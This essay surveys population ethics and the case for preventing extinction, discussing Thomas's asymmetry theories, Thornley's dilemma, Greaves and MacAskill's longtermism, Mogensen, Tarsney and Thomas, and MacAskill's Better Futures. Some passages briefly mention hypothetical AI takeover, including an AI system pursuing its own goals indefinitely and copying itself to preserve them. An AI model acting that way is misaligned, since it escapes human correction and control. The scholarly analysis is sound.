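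The principles are open to dispute. Egalitarians might reject Personwise Supervenience, because rearranging one person's luck can make people less equal in a given state. Variable-value views violate Scale Invariance. Statewise Supervenience implies that creating Eve at 1 on heads or at 10 on tails is just like creating Ann at 1 on heads or Bea at 10 on tails. One might object that only Eve stands to gain if we choose tails. Drawing on the philosopher Anna Mahtani, Thomas replies that when we are unsure who will be born, we can turn one case into the other just by relabelling the possible people. Anyone who rejects the principle has to explain which labels are right.

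### Narrow or wide, hard or soft

The theorem leaves open what to do in risk-free cases, where Thomas identifies two main disagreements. One concerns the non-identity problem. Suppose we can create either Eve with welfare 1 or a different person with welfare 10. On a "narrow" theory we may do either, because Eve's life would be good and could not have been better. On a "wide" theory we ought to create the happier person, just as we ought to give Eve 10 instead of 1 if we could. The wide verdict is popular but awkward to explain if we have no duty to create good lives. It also seems less compelling in some cases. Few people, for example, would object to creating a horse instead of a human with a better life.

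The other disagreement is about losses to people who exist anyway. Adam can either live alone with a welfare level of 10, or live at 9 alongside Eve and Cain, who would also be at 9. On a "hard" theory, creating Eve and Cain is wrong because Adam would be worse off. On a "soft" theory, both options are permissible because the good new lives can justify Adam's loss.

Hard theories match intuition in some cases. The philosopher Melinda Roberts points out that we ought to feed a starving child before creating a happy one. Soft theories also permit, though they don't require, the move to a huge population in the Repugnant Conclusion. But if Eve's and Cain's good lives can justify creating Abel at −1, it is puzzling that they can't justify a small loss to Adam. The three principles also turn Adam's case into a choice about one person, who could have either a one-in-three chance of existing at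 10 or a certain life at 9. On a hard theory we ought to choose the one-in-three chance, which is difficult to accept.

### Offsetting

Thomas gives a formula for each of the four combinations and finds the narrow, soft theory the most natural. In a choice between options x and y, necessary people exist under both and contingent people under only one. T stands for total welfare, and "good" and "bad" refer to contingent people with good and bad lives. The strength of the reasons to choose x over y is

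R(x/y) = [T_nec(x) − T_nec(y) + T_bad(x) − T_bad(y)] offset by [T_good(x) − T_good(y)]

If R is positive, we ought to choose x; if it is negative, we ought to choose y; and if it is zero, we may choose either. The first bracket is the difference in harm. "Offset by" means that when the second bracket has the opposite sign, it can reduce the first to zero but not reverse it. When both have the same sign, the second has no effect.

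If x is creating no one and y is creating three people whose lives are worth 10, 10 and −1, the first bracket is 0 − (−1) = 1, in favour of creating no one. The second is 0 − 20 = −20, which more than cancels the first, so R is 0 and both options are permissible. The Total View would require us to create the three people, for a net gain of 19, and the Harm Minimization View would forbid it. If the two good lives were worth only 0.2 each, they would offset 0.4 of the harm, and the remaining 0.6 would make it wrong to create the group.

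Under uncertainty, the theory uses expected totals and classifies people as necessary or contingent separately in each state. It always permits an option with the highest expected total welfare, but doesn't always require it.

On the narrow, hard theory, good new lives can offset bad new lives but not losses to necessary people. The wide theories match as many contingent people as possible across the two options and treat the matched people as if they were necessary. If one option has 20 contingent people in expectation and the other has 10, the Asymmetry applies only to the extra 10.

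### Choosing among three or more options

Comparing options in pairs can lead in a circle. One of Thomas's cases has three options. In the small world, Adam lives alone at welfare level 100. In the equal world, Adam, Eve and Cain all live at 105. In the rich world, Adam lives at 95, and Eve and Cain live at 125. On a narrow, hard theory, we ought to choose the equal world over the small one, because Adam gains 5. We ought to choose the rich world over the equal one, because the same three people exist in both and gain 30 in total. But we ought to choose the small world over the rich one, because Adam would otherwise lose 5.

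Elections can produce the same kind of cycle, when different majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Thomas therefore borrows a voting rule, Markus Schulze's "beatpath" method. An arrow runs from each option to every option that ought to be chosen over it, labelled with the strength of the reasons for that choice. A path of arrows is as strong as its weakest arrow. An option is impermissible if some path leads from it to a rival and every path back is weaker. The path from the equal world to the rich one has strength 30 and the path back has strength 5, so the equal world is impermissible. The small and rich worlds are tied, and both are permissible.

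Under this rule, an option that wins every pairwise comparison is the only permissible one. The Harm Minimization View does not guarantee this, as an example from the philosopher Jacob Ross shows. In the first option, Adam lives alone with welfare of 10. In the second, Adam and Eve both have 20. In the third, Adam has −200 and Eve has 100. The second option wins both comparisons, but Eve's 20 counts as a harm of 80 because she could have had 100 in the third, so the view requires the first option.

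### What the theories imply about extinction

Thomas applies all four theories to a stylised choice. Option A, the status quo, makes a great future very likely but leaves small and equal chances of extinction and of a drab future, which would have as many people as the great one but with lives that are on average barely worth living. For the same sacrifice by present people, option B would replace extinction with the great future, and option C, a trajectory change, would replace the drab future with the great one.

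The numbers in this example are illustrative, not Thomas's. The great future has 1,000 people, each with welfare 10. The drab future has 1,000 different people, 500 with welfare 1, 400 with 0 and 100 with −5, so its total welfare is zero. Under A, extinction and the drab future each have a probability of 1%. B and C each reduce present people's total welfare by 1. On the Total View, B and C are equally good, each with a net expected gain of 99.

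On the narrow, soft theory, B's cost of 1 counts against choosing it over A, but the expected 100 units of welfare in good new lives offset that cost, so we may choose either. C prevents 5 units of expected suffering at a cost of 1, so we ought to choose C over A, with strength 4. Between B and C, the 5 extra units of expected welfare in good lives under B offset the suffering that C prevents. The table gives each theory's pairwise verdicts and their strengths, and what is permissible when all three options are available.

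| Theory | A or B | A or C | B or C | Permissible among all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, soft | either | C (4) | either | B and C |
| Narrow, hard | A (1) | C (4) | either | C |
| Wide, soft | either | C (99) | either | B and C |
| Wide, hard | A (1) | C (99) | C (50) | C |

None of the four theories permits the status quo. Thomas found this surprising, especially for the narrow, soft theory, which is intuitively the most permissive. On all four, present people ought to make a sacrifice for the long-term future, although people often take the Asymmetry to imply that this future matters little. In his talk, Thomas concluded that a great many views would support efforts to reduce the number and severity of bad future lives.

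But none of the theories requires B, and Thomas thinks it would be difficult to adjust the case so that any of them did. His model leaves out the deaths of people now alive, which would count in favour of B on all four theories.

On the narrow theories, the case against A also depends on how many lives in the drab future are bad. If only 10 people were at −5 instead of 100, C would prevent just 0.5 units of expected suffering at a cost of 1. The narrow, soft theory would then permit all three options, and the narrow, hard theory would require A. The wide theories would still rule A out, because they count the whole improvement from the drab future to the great one. Thomas mentions, but tentatively rejects, another version of the narrow, hard theory, on which good lives offset bad ones within each future separately. The drab future's good and bad lives then cancel out, so nothing justifies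 C's cost and A is required.

### The published version

The paper appeared online in November 2022 and in print in 2023. Thomas (2022) develops two theories instead of four. The two differ over the non-identity problem. He argues for the soft position, on which he had been non-committal in 2019, that creating good lives can justify doing harm but cannot require it. The hard theories and some of the material on cycles appear only in his working paper.

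In the published version, according to Campbell and Kaczmarek's *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm* (2024), an option is permissible if and only if there is no available alternative that we ought to choose over it. Soft theories can use this simpler rule because the option with the most expected welfare never loses a pairwise comparison. In the extinction example, the rule permits B and C, as beatpath does.

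Campbell and Kaczmarek object that the theory can require us to harm someone in order to spare that same person a smaller harm:

| | George | Jane |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 100 | never exists |
| Option 2 | 101 | 0 |
| Option 3 | −100 | 202 |

Option 2 beats option 1, because it is better for George. Option 3 beats option 2, because Jane gains 202 and George loses 201. If only options 1 and 3 were available, we could choose either, since Jane's good life offsets George's loss. With all three available, we must choose option 3 because it is the only unbeaten one, even though the only complaint against option 1 is that George could have had one unit more. The Total View also requires option 3, but the requirement is harder to explain on Thomas's theory, because there Jane's welfare can justify creating her but can't make it a duty, as it can on the Total View.

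A milder case with the same structure bears on extinction. In the forum post *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (2024), Thornley describes an argument by his colleague Tomi Francis. A hundred existing people could live alone at welfare level 40, or ten billion new people could join them. If the new people join, either everyone is at 41, or the original hundred are at 40 and the newcomers are at 100. Francis reasons that everyone at 41 is better than the hundred living alone, and that the outcome with newcomers at 100 is better still, so it is good to add the newcomers at 100. On Thomas's theories, the hundred may live alone if the only alternative is to create the newcomers at 100, but they must create them if everyone at 41 is also an option. So even a theory of the Asymmetry can imply a duty to create future people, depending on what other options are available.

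### Thornley's dilemma

Thornley (2024), in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, argues against every theory on which we may but need not create good lives. Against narrow theories, he imagines that we can create Amy at 1 or Bobby at 100, which narrow theorists regard as equally permissible. Then he adds the option of creating both at 10. He thinks every possible verdict on the three options is implausible:

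- If creating Amy alone is still permissible, we may choose it even though creating both would be better for her, would add another good life and would leave everyone equal.
- If creating both is permissible, we may give Bobby 10 instead of 100 just to add a mediocre life.
- If only creating Bobby alone is permissible, an option that is itself wrong has made it wrong to create Amy alone.

Thornley compares the last verdict to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who chose apple pie over blueberry, then switched to blueberry when he heard there was also cherry.

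Thomas's narrow, soft theory yields this last verdict. Creating both beats creating Amy alone by 9, and creating Bobby alone beats creating both by 80. A defender can reply that the new option changes the case against creating Amy alone, because she could now have had 10, whereas the option of cherry pie doesn't change anything about the apple pie. Campbell and Kaczmarek suggest a defence of this kind for a nearly identical case. The reply seems good for anyone who already thinks that harm depends on the available alternatives.

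Wide theorists can say that only creating Bobby was ever permissible, but they have trouble when the choices come one after the other. Suppose we first decide whether to create Amy at 1 and later whether to create Bobby at 100. If we create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, the result is the same as choosing Amy over Bobby, which wide theorists think is wrong. Suppose also that we make each of these choices by pulling a lever. If wide theorists permit the sequence, then pulling the two levers in turn is permissible, but pulling them together when someone has tied them is wrong. If they forbid it, then whether a friend may have a child depends on her past choices. She must have the child if she once had a less happy one, and must not if she once declined to have a happier one.

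A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that people who know both choices are coming should treat them as a single plan, and that if the second choice comes as a surprise, a worse result is bad luck rather than wrongdoing. Thornley replied that someone who knew about both choices in advance, and passed up a child who would have had 101, would be forbidden decades later to have a child at 100. Judging whole plans helps explain why the past matters, but this consequence is still hard to accept. Thomas's 2019 paper does not address sequential choice.

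Thornley concludes that, other things being equal, we are required to create people who would have good lives, and that governments should plausibly do more to prevent extinction this century. He supports the second conclusion by arguing that many of the remaining theories give us a strong additional reason to prevent extinction. Not all of them do, because the dilemma does not affect the Average View or views with high critical levels, and on either of these a future full of good lives can still be a loss.

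## 2020 to 2026: whether the case for preventing extinction survives a change of theory

In Thomas's main example, every version of the Asymmetry required present people to make some sacrifice for the long-term future, but none required that sacrifice to go towards preventing extinction. A similar contrast matters to the defence of strong longtermism, the view that the most important feature of our present choices is their effect on the distant future. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) first argue for this view on the assumption that we should maximise expected total welfare, then ask how much of the argument still holds without it.

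### What a hundred dollars buys

Their benchmark for doing good in the near term is giving out bednets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They compare this with three ways of protecting the far future:

- Detecting the remaining asteroids more than 10 km across would cost at most $1.2 billion.
- Spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce the risk of extinction from a pandemic this century, which they put at about 1 in 22,000, by a hundredth of its size.
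- Spending $1 billion on AI safety and policy would avert at least 1% of the risk of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse. They put that risk at 0.1% or more this century.

The benefit depends on how many future lives are at stake. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, mainly because humanity might settle space or create conscious digital minds, but they also try much lower figures. The table shows the lives gained per $100, or the equivalent in value.

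| | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The lowest estimate corresponds to ten billion lives per century on Earth for a million years. On that estimate, only AI work does better than bednets, which beat asteroid detection easily and pandemic preparedness narrowly. But the AI figure has the weakest evidence, since it rests on surveys of expert opinion and a guess about what $1 billion can achieve. The figures also describe the world of 2021, and Greaves and MacAskill say their argument depends on how neglected this work is.

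They concede that the gains from preventing extinction may exceed those from bednets only on controversial axiologies, such as the Total View. Most of the lives in the first two rows belong to people who would otherwise never exist, and on a person-affecting view it is not bad if those people never exist.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that we can also change the trajectory of a civilisation that survives. An AI system far more capable than humans might take over and pursue its own goals indefinitely. Or a dictator might use such a system to crush all opposition and then hand power to an AI successor with the same ideology. In many of these scenarios the future has a huge population whatever we do, though it may consist largely of digital minds. They think nearly all plausible theories favour making such a population better off. This holds even if we expect the future to be bad overall, in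 which case preventing extinction would be a mistake.

The reply is partly right, but the trillion lives in the table don't apply to other theories. That figure depends on an AI catastrophe being equivalent to extinction on the Total View. Someone who rejects the Total View needs a different number, based on how much worse the bad trajectory would be for the people living in it and how likely it is that anyone would be alive then. Greaves and MacAskill also acknowledge that on some narrow person-affecting views, any two futures with different people are incomparable, and they reject these views for that reason. Thomas's narrow theories are harder to dismiss, and on them a better trajectory matters only to the extent that it prevents bad lives.

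### Whether we owe anyone a better future

A trajectory change would alter who is born, so the people in the better future would not have existed in the worse one. In *Staking Our Future*, a response to the 2019 draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, Mogensen accepts that such a change would make the future better but doubts that we have an obligation to bring it about.

In that draft, Greaves and MacAskill used what Mogensen calls the Stakes Principle to argue from value to obligation. When enough value is at stake, moral constraints and the freedom to favour our own interests tend to be insignificant in comparison, so we ought to do whatever is best. Mogensen tests the principle on an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is stuck under electrical equipment at a television station, receiving painful shocks, and we can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup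 match. Many people think we should free him however many viewers would miss the match. But if small pleasures add up, a large enough audience would make it better to leave him there. So a great deal of value can be at stake without obliging us to do what is best.

Future people stand to gain far more than an hour of football, so Mogensen relies mainly on the non-identity problem. Hiroko can conceive now and have a blind child, or wait a year and have a different child who can see. Mogensen assumes, as most people do, that blindness lowers welfare, and he agrees that it would be better if she waited. But she may have the blind child if the only alternative is no child, and she may have no child if the only alternative is a sighted one. He thinks anyone who says she may not have the blind child instead of the sighted one must explain why. They can't appeal to her own welfare, because we can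 suppose that she would be equally happy whatever she did.

Mogensen argues that if Hiroko may conceive without waiting once, she may do so each time she faces the same choice, and she may plan to. More value is lost with each repetition, but no number of repetitions makes the policy wrong. He explains this by distinguishing a reason's power to justify an act from its power to require one. As on Thomas's narrow, soft theory, the goodness of a possible life can justify an act but not require one, while the badness of a miserable life can require us not to create it.

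The 2021 version of the paper uses a more careful principle. According to Thornley's *Summary*, we should choose an action with much better effects than the alternatives if it requires a comparatively small personal sacrifice and violates no serious moral constraint. Hiroko's repeated choice still seems to be a counterexample for anyone who shares Mogensen's verdict, because waiting requires no sacrifice from her and wrongs nobody.

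Mogensen admits that many people don't share it. He suspects that our reaction depends on the child falling below a norm, since few of us think parents must wait to have a child with unusually sharp senses. He expects most improvements to the long-term future to resemble the sharp-senses case, replacing people who would do well with others who would do better. That may be right about economic growth or medicine, but it is less convincing about a permanent dictatorship. If many lives under it were miserable, Mogensen's own view would give us a reason to prevent them, and we could be obliged to do so unless the same future held enough good lives to justify letting them begin.

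### The Average View in a crowded universe

The Average View seems to limit how much survival can matter, because adding people can never raise the average above their own level. Tarsney and Thomas show that this limit has little practical effect if enough other people exist whatever we do. Suppose this background population has n people with average welfare c, and one of our options adds m people with average welfare w. The new average is

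(nc + mw) / (n + m) = c + m(w − c) / (n + m)

If n is much larger than m, the denominator is close to n for every option, so each option changes the average by about m(w − c)/n. On a critical-level view whose level is c, the value of the added people is exactly m(w − c), and dividing every option's value by the same n doesn't change their ranking. So with a large enough background population, the Average View ranks options as a critical-level view does, with the background average as the critical level.

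For example, adding 1,000 people at welfare 5 to a background of 1,000,000 at welfare 2 raises the average by 0.002997. Multiplying this by the size of the background gives 2,997. The critical-level view gives 1,000 × (5 − 2) = 3,000.

The background population can also change which option the Average View favours. Suppose ten billion people live at welfare 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or add 100 billion people at 1.5. If nobody else exists, the Average View favours raising the ten billion, because adding people brings the average to only about 1.45. If there are also more than about 4.3 billion others with an average welfare of zero, the Average View favours adding the new people.

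Tarsney and Thomas define the background as the number of individuals at each welfare level who exist whichever option we choose. It doesn't matter who they are, so future people can be part of the background even if our choice determines their identities. Past individuals include about 10¹¹ humans and, on a conservative estimate, 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals since the extinction of the dinosaurs. Counting all vertebrates over the past 500 million years gives at least 5 × 10²⁰. If life is common in the universe, at least 99% of it is probably beyond our reach, and that part would outnumber any population our descendants could form.

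A defender of the Average View might give simple animals less weight. Tarsney and Thomas reply that even if we weight mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, the weighted total is still about 10¹³, a thousand times the present human population. The defender might instead average only over those whom our actions could still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this abandons the aim of making the world as a whole better, and that two people who accept the restricted view but act at different times can produce an outcome that both consider worse than another they could have reached.

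They apply this to extinction by asking how much welfare the present generation should give up for a small reduction in risk. In their example, ten billion people now live at welfare 1, 10¹⁷ future people would live at welfare 2, the background average is zero, and the risk of catastrophe is 50%. The table applies their results to a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk.

| Theory and background | Sacrifice worth making, per present person |
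|---|---|
| Average View, no background | 0.000000002 |
| Average View, 10¹³ in the background | 0.000004 |
| Average View, 10²⁰ in the background | 0.02 |
| Critical level of zero, any background | 0.02 |

With the largest background, the Average View supports giving up 2% of everyone's welfare, just as the Total View does. With a background of 10¹³, survival matters about 2,000 times more than it would with no background, but a longer future would hardly increase the importance of survival.

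All this assumes that future people would be better off than the background average. If they would be worse off, survival is bad on the Average View, and a larger background makes it worse. If animals make up most of the background, its average is probably near zero and may be negative, so almost any future of decent lives is a gain. If advanced alien civilisations make up most of it, the average could be very high or very low. With an alien average of 4, each future life at 2 would count as a loss of 2 on the Average View and a gain of 2 on the Total View. The Total View would then no longer simply outweigh the Average View, at least if we compare the two theories by the value of a benefit to someone alive now.

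Variable-value views behave in the same way in the limit. Several egalitarian theories instead come to resemble prioritarianism, which adds up welfare but gives more weight to the worse off. *The Saturation View*, a draft for a paper that Tarsney will co-author, proposes another non-additive theory, which is meant to depend on the background in a more limited way. How it should treat very bad worlds is still unresolved.

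### Suffering, animals and conserving humanity

Mogensen's 2023 survey, a shorter version of which appeared in the book *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), makes a different argument about the background population. If wild animals have made up most of the background and their lives have been bad on average, then on the Average View human survival could be desirable even if most future human lives were slightly bad too. The survey contains several results like this, where a theory supports survival or extinction for a reason its defenders might not welcome.

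He begins with suffering, and with the claim that the Asymmetry favours extinction. That claim assumes that something bad plus something neutral must be bad, which believers in neutrality already have to deny. Mogensen compares three worlds:

| | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| World 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| World 3 | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Neutrality implies that world 2 is no worse than world 1, because world 2 only adds good lives. World 3 seems better than world 2, because Csaba gains 4 and Beom-seok loses 2. World 1 is therefore not better than world 3, even though world 3 adds a bad life along with a good one, so the good life cancels the badness of the bad one.

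The same reasoning makes it hard to use the Asymmetry in favour of survival, because neutral additions can cancel something good as well as something bad. In a similar example, Afryea gains one unit of welfare while a new person comes into existence at welfare 1, and the result is not better than leaving things as they were. So even for someone who values humanity's survival for its art or science, the addition of billions of new people with good lives may cancel that value.

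Animals complicate the Total View's support for survival. Mogensen cites estimates that land vertebrate numbers fell by an average of 28% over about forty years. If wild animals have lives barely worth living, and humans displace enough of them, human survival means fewer but better lives. The Total View then ranks survival below extinction, just as it ranks the smaller, better-off population lower in the Repugnant Conclusion. If those animals' lives are bad, their decline counts in favour of survival instead. Mogensen doesn't try to work out which effect is larger.

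Critical-level views change this calculation. A level high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion is probably above the welfare of most animals, so those animals' lives would make the world worse even if the lives were good for them. Human destruction of wildlife would then hardly count against us. Setting a lower level for simpler species would imply that a large enough number of barely happy ants is better than any number of flourishing humans. Mogensen also considers a future described by the economist Robin Hanson, in which digital copies of people do most of the work and many exist for only minutes or hours. A positive critical level could make that future a catastrophe even if every copy enjoyed its brief life.

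Mogensen thinks that the philosopher Johann Frick's idea of conserving humanity for its own sake supports human survival less than people have claimed. Conservatives of this sort want to preserve things that are good on the whole, and a species capable of great cruelty may not qualify. They also have reason to object to humanity's destruction of so many other species that they would want to preserve. Anyone who combines Frick's view with the Asymmetry also has to explain why new lives don't cancel the value of preserving humanity.

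### Rivals to extinction prevention on the Total View

Even the Total View may not single out extinction as the risk to work on. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) accept that we should maximise the number of good lives over all time, but question the assumption that humanity would return to its former numbers after any lesser disaster. The final version appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025.

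In standard economic models, the number of children people have depends on their wages and wealth, which depend on the amount of capital per worker. The size of the economy as a whole makes no difference. Suppose a nuclear war kills half of all people and destroys half of all factories, houses and machines. The survivors have as much capital each as before, so they earn the same and have the same number of children. The population may go on growing, but it remains half of what it would have been. The war therefore eliminates 50% of present lives and 50% of future ones, while extinction would eliminate 100% of both, so the number of future lives lost for each person killed is the same in both cases.

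To turn this into a claim about cost-effectiveness, Alexandrie and Eden assume that governments care only about present lives and already divide their spending so that the last dollar spent on each risk saves the same number of those lives. Under these assumptions, an extra philanthropic dollar does as much for the long run when spent on preventing such a war as when spent on preventing extinction.

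Alexandrie and Eden also describe how a philanthropist could increase the population by saving lives with bednets and providing each person saved with an average share of the world's capital. Saving a life costs about $5,000 and the capital about $40,000 more, so $100 adds about 0.0022 people, or 2.75 × 10⁻¹³ of the world's eight billion. If this proportional increase lasts and the future would otherwise hold 10²⁴ people, the gain is 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives, more than a thousand times the figure for pandemic preparedness in Greaves and MacAskill's table. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking this number literally and offer it only to show that other interventions can rival extinction prevention.

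One objection is that the calculation needs today's fertility patterns to last as long as humanity does. Most of the 10²⁴ lives belong to futures in which our descendants settle space or run on computers, where energy and habitable places may well limit their numbers. A population that has lost half its members could eventually fill the same places, so the early loss would make little difference to the total. Alexandrie and Eden agree that populations recover when resources are the limit, but say that we could then permanently increase the supply of resources instead, for instance by protecting farmland. But farmland on Earth would be a negligible share of a galaxy-wide civilisation's resources. Their more speculative suggestion, settling space sooner so that fewer galaxies have moved out of reach, avoids this problem, but it would have to be cheap enough to compete with preventing extinction.

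### Survival or a better future

MacAskill has since put more weight on trajectory change. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays that the research organisation Forethought published in 2025, he treats the expected value of the future as the chance that we survive multiplied by the value of the future if we do. Suppose the chance of survival is 80%, and a surviving civilisation would achieve 10% of the value of the best future we could realistically reach. The expected value is then 8% of that value. Removing all risk of extinction would raise it to 10%. Making the future as good as realistically possible if we survive, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

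The comparison covers how much there is to gain, but not how much a given effort would achieve. It also depends heavily on the 10% figure. If survivors would instead achieve 90% of the best feasible value without our help, removing the risk of extinction would add 18 percentage points and perfecting the future would add only 8.

Improving the future can be good even on some theories that count survival as bad. If the critical level is 7, making a future at welfare 6 more likely makes things worse, but raising that future's welfare to 8 turns the loss into a gain. Narrow person-affecting views give weaker support, because on these views replacing good lives with better ones achieves nothing. Mogensen's doubts about obligation also apply to much of what MacAskill hopes to gain.

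An improvement also has to last, and a good constitution or a decent set of values can erode, whereas extinction is permanent without anyone having to maintain it. Greaves and MacAskill also relied on AI here, because an AI system that controlled a civilisation could copy itself and keep its goals for as long as the civilisation existed. If nothing can keep a better trajectory in place for that long, most of the gain from improving the future disappears, and preventing extinction is again the more valuable aim on the Total View.
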